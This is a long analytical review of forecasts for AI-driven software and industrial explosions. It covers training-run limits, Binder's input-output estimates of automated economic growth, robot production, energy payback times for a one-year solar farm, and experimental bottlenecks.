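Once rounds reach the floor, random delays partly cancel out over many rounds. If each two-week round typically varied in length by 50%, independently of the others, the total for 26 rounds would typically be off by only about 10%. Delays don't average out in this way during the acceleration, because the next few rounds take up most of the remaining time.

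Li and colleagues calculated the size of this uncertainty in a model with no floor and random waits between improvements. If each improvement doubles ability and the returns to research take illustrative values, the expected time until ability becomes infinite is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time. Even for a forecaster who knows every parameter, there is a 90% chance that the actual time will be between 2.1 and 7.1 times the doubling time. This range shrinks in months as the explosion gets closer, but not relative to the time remaining.

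The regular phase might also be so short that forecasters would barely have time to measure the new trend before it ended. If software can improve only a thousandfold in total, steady growth between the acceleration and the ceiling would last about five months with a one-month floor and about one month with a two-week floor.

### What stops the rounds from getting shorter

Ord's examples of generation times range from decades for a successor to EUV lithography, through months for a better way of pretraining a model, to seconds for a change to an agent's scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A twenty-year generation is about 630 million times as long as a one-second one.

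The fastest loops probably can't drive progress for long, because an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model soon runs out of improvements. Among the slower loops, training a new model most obviously slows software progress. Each round also includes work before the training run. Companies run experiments and, as Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, generate synthetic data.

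Epoch AI finds that the time companies spend training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to stop growing at around nine months. A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips, but the company must keep the methods and hardware it started with. In a simple model of this trade-off, the best length in years is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the product of the yearly improvements in software and hardware. Epoch AI's figures are threefold for software and 1.35-fold for hardware, which gives 8.6 months.

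If software progress became ten times as fast, the same formula would give about one month. Companies would then have good reason to shorten their runs long before they reached any physical limit, so the past trend towards longer runs is little evidence that runs must be long.

Better software could shorten training runs if it were used to train an equally capable model with less computing power, instead of a more capable one with the same amount. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Shortening training runs to match takes one more doubling, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

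Retraining adds a much longer delay if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs still take 100 days. In Forethought's simulations of this case, going from full automation to infinite ability takes 1.3 to 8 months without retraining and 4.6 to 27 months with it, depending on how strongly research feeds on itself. The longest time is about six times the shortest in both cases, so retraining gives people more time to react but doesn't make the date easier to forecast in relative terms. The simulations reach infinite ability only because they set no minimum length for a research cycle.

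More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point. Data has to pass through a model's layers in order, and the company has to finish each update to the model before starting the next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate the shortest possible run as

80 × N × L × t / b.

N is the number of parameters in the model, L is the number of blocks of layers, t is the minimum time for one matrix multiplication, and b is the number of tokens in each batch of training data. They assume that L is about 100, t is 9 microseconds and b is 4 million. The minimum training time is then five hours for a model with a trillion parameters, and about six days for a run of 10²⁹ operations, the size Forethought assumes for the first AI that can do all the research.

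Few companies could get near that limit. A run of 10²⁹ operations in six days would need about 96 million H100 chips working at full efficiency, compared with about 6 million for a three-month run. For runs of that size, the shortest practical run time depends on how many chips a company has, which makes it easier to forecast. But better software reduces the number of operations needed, and forecasters know much less about software improvements than about chip supply.

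Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but *Seesaw* (2025) explains that increasing the batch size beyond a critical point speeds up training little further. Training time can even become the limit well before the number of chips does. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates to a run that trains many times on the same data with small batches and gets close to the best possible result. It would need only 6,144 H100s but take 22.6 years.

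If each round multiplied ability by 1.5 regardless of its length, a three-month minimum per round would mean fivefold growth a year, and a six-day minimum would mean about 50-billion-fold growth. The real range is probably narrower, because a six-day round leaves less time for experiments and would probably achieve less. Improvements made after training could make some rounds shorter than any full training run. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI better than humans will have to create its own high-quality training data, which should slow progress without stopping it.

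### Measuring ability and reporting generation times

Whether growth looks exponential depends on how people measure ability. For example, Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both measures describe the same progress, because an Elo rating is based on the logarithm of those odds.

The choice of measure also changes how uncertain a forecast seems. At month 72 in the worked example, the abilities under the two floors differ by a factor of about 1,000. On a scale that counts powers of ten, they are 4.9 and 7.9, which differ by a factor of only 1.6.

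Some measures could become infinite without AI becoming infinitely capable. For example, METR's time horizon would be infinite if AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. Ord points out that such an AI might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

Growth figures can't show whether an explosion has begun. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising that way, ability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-sustaining progress, and that the feedback delay affects how soon anyone could detect such progress.

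Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. In the worked example with a one-month floor, a company would report successive rounds of 1.3, 1.03, 1 and 1 months. Outsiders could recognise the floor by about month 58, when ability had grown roughly 300-fold, and could then forecast the steady phase from the length of each round and the gain it brings.

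## Calculating how fast automated industry could grow with today's technology

Faster research can improve AI on existing chips, but only physical industry can produce more robots, power plants and chip factories. If robots and AI replaced human labour throughout industry, growth would depend on how quickly factories, mines and power plants could produce more of themselves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that an automated US economy could double in under eleven months using 2017 production methods.

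The calculation applies some time after the late stage begins, because AI that can do all AI research might still have few robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they have lacked vision and intelligence.

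At present, a country that keeps building factories runs out of people to staff them, so it makes sense to consume about four-fifths of output and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If industry could also manufacture its workers, it could reinvest far more.

### Two industries that build each other

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann later worked out how to calculate the fastest growth that an economy described by such tables could sustain.

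Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine factories, both use the same kind of machine, and robots do all the work. A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory builds two new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

An economy with 200 machines grows fastest with 100 in each industry. The steelworks make 2,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 200 machines the factories can build. After replacing the 20 that wear out, the economy gains 180 machines, so its Von Neumann growth rate is 0.9 a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, the economy doubles in about nine months.

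An economy with the wrong mix of machines grows more slowly at first. With 160 machines in steelworks and 40 in machine factories, it would have plenty of steel but build only 80 machines a year. Its growth rate would be 0.3 until it had built up the machine factories.

For many industries, the same calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of each industry. Per unit of output, A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D gives the replacements it needs for worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of equipment and buildings it needs. Only one solution gives every industry a positive output, and the value of g in that solution is the Von Neumann growth rate.

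### The result for the United States

Binder combines the US tables for 398 industries with government data on their equipment and buildings and how fast these wear out. Equipment typically depreciates by 10–20% a year and buildings by 2–4%. Adding roads, water systems and public power utilities brings the total stock to about $34 trillion.

Two extra industries, which make robots and AI servers, supply the replacements for workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and runs nearly all the time, so it does the work of about four people. If its labour is worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The estimate of 130 workers relies on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain.

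The growth rate also depends on how many hours factories run. In the table, which adds one complication at a time, "emergency use" means running every plant around the clock except for maintenance, as in wartime.

| Growth rate per year | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| With robot and compute costs | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 10.5 months |
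| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| With construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

The central result is a continuous growth rate of 0.79 a year, which multiplies output by 2.2 each year. The cost of robots and compute barely lowers this rate, because they make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with over a third for construction and machinery. If robots and compute cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46 and the economy doubles in a year and a half. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the compute needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so the cost could rise more than tenfold.

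The result doesn't depend much on using American data. With free labour and a coarser set of 45 industries, the rate is 0.54 for the United States and ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data Binder considers unreliable.

### Mining, electricity and consumption

Rapid growth would force mining companies to use poorer deposits. If all mining needed five times as much equipment per unit of output, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 a year. If it needed ten times as much, growth would fall to 0.32. Oil and gas account for most of this decline. Copper could become much more expensive to mine, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses.

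Oil is a tighter constraint. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 billion to 1 trillion of the about 1.5 trillion barrels still recoverable. An economy five times the present size would need another source of energy.

With projected 2030 costs, an economy that ran entirely on nuclear power would grow at 0.50 a year, and one that ran on solar power with four hours of batteries would grow at 0.45. Even the solar figure is optimistic, because four hours of storage doesn't last through the night. Both rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, which allows for more expensive energy by doubling the equipment that mining needs. The rates in the later rows of the table may therefore be too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

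Consumption changes the doubling time the most. Binder uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. They reinvest a little over half of output, which raises the doubling time from 14 months to a little over two years. He doesn't regard this as a prediction, because competition between countries could push reinvestment much higher.

### What construction delays do

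A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. Binder illustrates the cost of waiting with a single industry whose equipment could copy itself at a rate a if new equipment started work immediately. With a delay of τ years, the equipment that starts work today comes from the output of τ years ago, when the industry was smaller. The growth rate g then satisfies

g × e^(gτ) = a.

If a is 0.8, a one-year delay lowers g from 0.8 to 0.49, since 0.49 × e^0.49 is 0.80. This raises the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.4. The table also shows the effect of better machines doubling a.

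| Delay in years | Growth if a is 0.8 | Doubling time in years | Growth if a is 1.6 | Gain from doubling a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.60 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 44% |

This is good evidence for the predictability claim. When delays are long, badly misjudging how productive machines will be leads to a smaller error in the forecast growth rate. But forecasters need to know the delay, because cutting it from two years to three months raises growth by about 80%.

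In the full model, delays of six months for buildings and about one month for equipment reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 a year. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so a six-month delay corresponds to a one-year build. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

These delays leave out time spent waiting in a queue. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows three months to make a large transformer, even though buyers wait years for one, and its fastest scenario assumes permits take no time. Leaving out this waiting time is reasonable once transformer factories have expanded to match demand, but it is too optimistic for the first few years of automation, when the queues would still exist.

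### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long changing the mix would take.

Binder starts with a simple version, in which investors put a share s of GDP into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the economy's equipment and buildings are worth v years of GDP, total output doubles after

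(1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s) years.

Because s is inside a logarithm, the time output takes to double depends only weakly on the amount invested. Investing 13% of GDP, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, doubles output in about five years. Investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve, so a 130-fold error in investment changes the predicted doubling time by a factor of only 2.4.

The detailed version covers 71 industries and assumes that a planner chooses the best investments without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder therefore uses them to measure the size of the economy. The table shows how many years their output takes to double at emergency use.

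| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Investing more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials saves a few months at most. Growth then speeds up as the mix of industries improves. With half of output invested and a half-year delay, the second doubling takes only 2.3 years.

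The model may be too pessimistic because it starts from today's industries. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over. Binder also notes that companies will probably have built up automated industry before AI can replace every worker. On the other hand, he may be too optimistic in assuming that investors redirect their money at once and that nobody builds the wrong things.

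### How many robots there are now

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, production would reach about 16 million a year in 2030.

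Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. They instead consider a scenario where robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. In that case, they think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

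New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of the scarcest kinds of reducer, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times current production. Reducers are also much easier to make than advanced chips.

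Past emergencies suggest that more money can speed up production a lot. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The forecast for robots is still wide, with a tenfold gap between the lowest achievable figure and the level that would need unusual luck. It also leaves out robots that build other robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after companies have deployed many of them.

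If production were at the low end, the number of robots would probably be well below that in Binder's model. This would matter less at first because people could still do much of the work. Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the boom.

### Older methods that grow faster

The calculation so far is based on the methods used in 2017, which companies chose because labour was expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster industry could grow if it used existing or older methods better suited to cheap robot labour.

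With a separate delay for each industry, the baseline growth rate is 0.68 a year. Removing offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and everything else that exists only for human workers raises it to 0.88. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and more labour-intensive production raise it further, to about 1.3–1.4.

Durability matters less in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years spends most of its life as a negligible part of the total stock, so it is better to build something cheaper and replace it. However, the upper estimate for this effect uses limits that the AI model Claude suggested for each type of equipment, without measurements to support them.

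Binder also applied the calculation to US tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each unit of output. If robot labour were almost free, it would make sense to run a steelworks with fifty workers and little machinery, which is a poor choice when people do the work.

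An automated economy could therefore go back to some old methods. Binder found 97 products he could compare across at least some of the years, and set the model to use the cheapest method for each. Using only the most comparable products, and removing what human workers need, gives 1.12 a year. Using all 97 and all the other changes except the separate adjustment for labour-intensive production gives 1.69–1.84 a year.

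His central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This is a large revision, even though the calculation adds no new technology. The calculation also shows that technological progress can lower the maximum growth rate, as it did over seventy years.

### Would chips hold everything back?

In a reply to the first part, one reader suggested that doubling the production of leading-edge chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling physical capital. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that building more chip factories can make up for long lead times. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables.

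The reader wasn't convinced that money could expand such a complex industry fast enough, but conceded that chips might not limit growth until after about four doublings.

Binder's own figures suggest that chips would be plentiful at first. If eight chips replace 130 workers, about 10 million would replace all of the roughly 160 million US workers. In late 2026, Broadcom alone was shipping Google's chips at a rate equivalent to 8 million H100s a year.

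A surplus of chips might not last, though. Suppose there were ten times as many chips as the automated economy needed. If the need grew at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year while the supply grew 20% a year, with no improvement in chip design, the surplus would disappear in a little under four years, after the need had doubled about four times.

The answer changes if each AI worker needs much more computing power. At 100 times Binder's estimate, which may be within Carlsmith's range, replacing the US workforce would take a billion chips, and the shortage would begin immediately. Binder agrees that a thousandfold higher cost could slow growth considerably, but expects more efficient AI to bring that cost down quickly.

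An engineer at a Samsung chip factory makes the opposing case in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. Advanced chip capacity is growing about 14% a year, and the engineer expects AI and humanoid robots to raise that rate to only 17–18% over the next two or three years. At those rates, capacity would take more than four years to double.

The engineer's main reason is that building chip factories, making their equipment and processing wafers all take time that better planning can't remove. Lithography machines need months of assembly and testing. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and engineers have to process real wafers to find out why chips fail. Humanoid robots would add little, because the factories are already highly automated. The engineer calls the growth figure a guess, though it is informed by experience working on these problems.

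Input-output tables are poorly suited to settling this dispute because they average over all the companies in an industry, which hides the fact that one company makes every EUV machine. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, which in effect assumes that American factories could make imported equipment like this from their usual inputs. Chips could therefore plausibly limit growth in the late stage, though probably not in its first few years if AI workers are as cheap to run as Binder expects.

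### Demand and regulation

Another reader asked who would buy the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that factories can build more factories without consumer demand, and that an arms race could use any amount of output. Binder argues that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for at least three doublings of output, but it doesn't show that people would keep reinvesting afterwards.

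Jobs that only people can do, or that customers want people to do, would limit growth less than it might seem. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. Binder expects AI to have taken over the tasks people still do by then.

He thinks regulation would slow growth but not stop it. If one state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. Forethought summarises his view as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

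This argument is stronger for steel and machinery than for advanced chips, which depend on a few suppliers that a handful of governments can control. Delay also matters more to a forecast than Binder suggests when he calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when AI will reach human level. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, an economy that starts three years late is about a sixth as large on any given date as one that starts on time.

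### A maximum or a forecast?

Input-output tables can produce accurate forecasts. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. But the economy was still using roughly the same production methods in 1950.

Binder's growth rates are maximums for particular methods and levels of investment. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, but the calculation does rule out some common reasons for expecting slow growth, such as the cost of robots.

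The possible rates are also far apart. At 0.32 a year, the rate with consumption, output grows about fivefold in five years. At 2 a year, the top of Binder's range for better methods, it grows about 22,000-fold. The time to grow tenfold is more certain, at 7.2 years in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

The method is most useful for the first few years after automation, when growth depends on factories and power plants that already exist. The United States would need about 2.4 years to double its utilities' output using 2017 technology, even with round-the-clock production, no construction delays and as much investment as industry could absorb. Anyone who predicts a faster start has to explain which new technology would make it possible.

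## Estimating how far new technology could move the physical limits

If AI uses only production methods people already know, Binder expects a fully automated economy to double its output roughly every year. But automated engineers would look for faster methods, so a forecaster also needs to know how much faster physics allows industry to grow and how soon AI could reach that rate.

### Energy payback time

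Every factory uses energy, so an economy's energy supply limits how fast it can grow. An energy system's payback time is how long it takes to deliver the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. If all of that energy goes into making more panels, their number grows at a continuous rate of a tenth per day and doubles in about a week. In general,

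shortest doubling time = ln 2 × payback time, or about 0.69 × payback time.

Even if labour, materials and machines were free, growth could not be faster than this. Using some of the energy for anything else makes it slower.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates payback times from the same US tables as before. If solar farms like today's powered the whole economy, the payback time for electricity generation would be 1.6 years, compared with about three weeks for steel and four for machine tools. Power supply alone would then keep the doubling time above 13 months. Including every other sector raises it to about 17 months.

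Fossil fuels allow faster growth. Oil and gas extraction then has the longest payback time, at about 40 days, and the whole economy could double in just over seven months.

### A solar farm that lasts one year

Manufacturers design today's solar panels to last about 25 years, and most of the panels' mass is there to make them durable. Since durability matters little in a fast-growing economy, Binder, with help from Claude, designed a complete solar power system in which every part lasts one year.

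The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that robots would roll out and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. One layer absorbs visible light and the other absorbs near-infrared.

Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 MJ. At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panel converts a quarter of it to electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts, or about 3.5 MJ a day. The film therefore takes 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make it.

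A working system also has to move the power and store some for the night. With 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines and enough batteries, the payback time is 10.4 days. The panels account for 1.8 days, the batteries for 2.0, and the cables, converters and transmission lines for the other 6.6.

### From payback time to doubling time

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the system could double in about a week. Binder then adds the costs this figure leaves out.

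| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the system | 35 | 7 days |
| The same, plus time to process materials | 29 | 9 days |
| The same energy, plus energy to build the factories | 20 | 13 days |
| All of these, plus time to build the factories | 16 | 16 days |

Processing time matters because factories use energy before the new panels produce any. As with construction delays, energy used τ days early counts e^(gτ) times as much, where g is the growth rate. The average wait here is only 2.4 days. Part of it is unavoidable, because a solar farm that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning.

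Factories matter more. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build, and making a year's output takes about 62 million MJ, so the cell uses as much energy in about 16 days of operation as it took to build. If the cell lasts one year, building it adds about 4% to the energy needed to make the aluminium. But if the economy grows at a continuous rate of 20 per year, the average machine is less than three weeks old, and building the cell adds over 80%.

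Binder's equation for the growth rate with factories is

g × (T + gK) = 1.

T is the payback time, 10.4 days. He calculates K by multiplying the days that each process contributes to the payback time by the days its factory needs to break even, then adding up the results. The total is 154, including 46 from aluminium smelting. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year.

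In the last row of the table, most factories take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest ones take up to five because their linings crack if they warm up too fast. Materials also take time to travel between factories, so Binder tried delays of up to twelve days on every link in the supply chain, for four designs with and without storage and long-distance transmission. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

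The factory figures are the least certain part, because Claude estimated the size and construction time of 36 kinds of plant. The delivery vehicles break even 19 times faster than today's trucking industry, partly because they run around the clock. As a check, Binder repeated the calculation with factories that need as much equipment as today's. The doubling time, ignoring delays, rose from 13 days to 32, so even a large error in the factory estimates would leave the doubling time at around a month.

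### What the design assumes

The system needs plenty of robot labour and several technologies that no one has yet used at scale. The most important is the double-layered perovskite cell. Laboratories have reached 28% efficiency with these cells, but moisture damages perovskite. The design relies on a thin coating of aluminium oxide to protect it outdoors for a year, and manufacturers would have to apply that coating faster than the method used for flexible electronics today allows.

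The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. One of their catalysts has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last for more than 8,000. If it doesn't last that long, using a simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency only from about 55% to 50%.

Supplying 100 terawatts would also take more iodine and caesium than the world's known reserves contain. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and doubling that every 16 days would take it past 100 terawatts in about 40 days. Even if the system could double that fast, it couldn't do so for long, because in about four and a half months it would reach 6,000 terawatts, roughly what solar panels covering all the world's land would supply.

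### The least energy that materials need

Separating a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy that no technology can reduce. Chemists calculate this minimum, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, from standard tables. The best iron and aluminium producers already use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio. Titanium producers use far more than the minimum for titanium, but every attempt to replace their process has failed. For copper, most of the energy goes into crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

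If producing every material in the solar power system took only the minimum possible energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. Better chemistry could therefore shorten this design's payback time at most threefold. The design's 10.4 days is already about 55 times shorter than today's 1.6 years, mainly because it uses much less material.

A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium in any future economy, but not about how many kilograms a power system will need. For example, Binder writes that if very small machines could do all their work next to the panels that power them, the economy would need no long transmission lines, and he can't rule out energy production that doubles in several days.

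A fast energy supply doesn't make the whole economy equally fast. With today's other technology and fossil fuels, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, cutting the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Steelworks and machine-tool factories would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough to keep pace with solar power. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, because their long supply chains make their limits hard to calculate from basic physics.

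### Learning by building

*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by Davidson and Hadshar, uses the rate at which costs have fallen in the past to estimate how quickly automated industry could grow. It divides this growth into three stages: first AI directs human workers, then robots run factories without people, and finally nanotechnology uses extremely small machines to build things.

AI could direct workers by watching through cameras they wear and advising each of them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive, and that AI could also triple output by running every firm as well as the best ones. Office workers who moved to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these three factors gives a twelvefold increase in output, which they round down to about tenfold.

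One reader doubted that the workforce could double, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Another thought the best workers might be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low. A third replied that studies of manual work usually don't find differences that large. These objections matter little to a long-range forecast, because the gain happens only once, so getting it wrong by a factor of two shifts the forecast by just one doubling.

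For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, in two ways. First, US manufacturing produces about half the value of its own equipment and buildings each year, so it could copy them in two years, or less if AI ran it better. Second, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. They raise this second figure to between one and two years because robot makers would need new factories, then halve it because AI would replace expensive human planning and design.

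Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the same factories can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. An experience curve shows how much a product's cost falls each time total production to date doubles. There is no reliable curve for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar use curves from other industries. Halving costs took 1 to 2.5 doublings of total production for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and 1 to 10 for chemicals. They conclude that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

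That range has large consequences. The table starts with a doubling time of one year and halves it after every one, three or five doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Robots after 5 years (start = 1) | Years until robots double every 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over a billion, if nothing else limits them | 1.9 |
| 3 | 256 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 9.7 |

The date varies fivefold, while the number of robots after five years varies by a factor of more than 30 million.

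Even the past curves depend on the measure. For computer chips, Davidson and Hadshar give a figure of 0.2 doublings, far below any other industry. A footnote explains that this figure counts cumulative spending on research. A reader who instead counted chips produced got about two doublings, roughly ten times as many.

A more serious objection is that how much an industry learns from experience should depend on who runs it. These curves all describe industries run by people, and one reader argued that superintelligent AI should learn more from each doubling of production. This seems right, but past data can't show how much more. An experience curve is therefore better evidence for the first few doublings than for later ones, when AI may be much more capable.

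Another reader pointed out that solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, which would prevent growth much faster than that. Someone replied that this was true only of current panels, since some plants double in a day or two. Binder's later design supports the reply, although his system is several times slower than those plants.

Davidson and Hadshar also use living things to estimate how fast robots could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest days or weeks as the fastest doubling time for robots. A reader objected that evolution shows a speed is possible but doesn't establish the maximum. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence on their own, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines.

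Extrapolating the experience curves doesn't give a usable maximum. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have made. At that number, their slowest curve would cut the doubling time to a few days, and their fastest to less than a second. No factory could build a robot in less than a second, so at least the fastest curve must stop holding before that point.

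### Slow feedback from the physical world

A forecaster may know that a faster technology is possible without knowing when it will be ready. Cotra addresses this timing by asking how many years of physical progress AI could fit into one year. The fast view implies hundreds, while sceptics expect a figure close to one. On the slow view, people would see changes in the physical world even before AI could do all of science.

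Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, argues that much of this disagreement is about how hard each science is. An AI that writes code can test it and get detailed error messages within milliseconds. If it needs a protein, it may have to hire someone to order one from a laboratory and wait for delivery. In some older predictions, AI created nanotechnology seconds after reaching human level. These predictions assumed that AI would skip the stage of needing a lot of trial and error and become clever enough to get the design right at the first attempt.

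Development time depends heavily on the number of attempts needed. If a better solar cell takes 100 two-week rounds of testing, and each round depends on the results of the last, development takes almost four years, and adding laboratories doesn't help. An AI that needed only ten rounds would finish in under five months, and one that needed a single round would finish in two weeks. Robots that cut each round to two days would shorten the full 100 rounds to about seven months.

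So far, AI has sped up thinking more than testing. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that included a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey may overrepresent frequent AI users because the researchers recruited participants through online panels.

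Some companies are also trying to speed up the experiments. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a visit to an autonomous laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots have replaced the benches. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Animal experiments are much harder to automate.

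Medicine will probably remain slow for longer than industry. Teslo (2026) argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that regulation and clinical trials will hold medicine back even more in the age of AI, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research won't change this. Solar panels don't need clinical trials, so medicine is a poor guide to how quickly industry could change.

Durability tests are a better example of unavoidable waiting in industry. The most direct way to show that a panel lasts a year outdoors is to leave it there for a year. Engineers can speed up the test with extra heat and moisture, but may then miss some kinds of failure. The wait could be shorter in a fast-growing system. If the system doubled every 16 days, equipment that failed after 100 days would slow growth by only about 1%, and a test of its lifetime could finish in 100 days.

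### Studying one technology at a time

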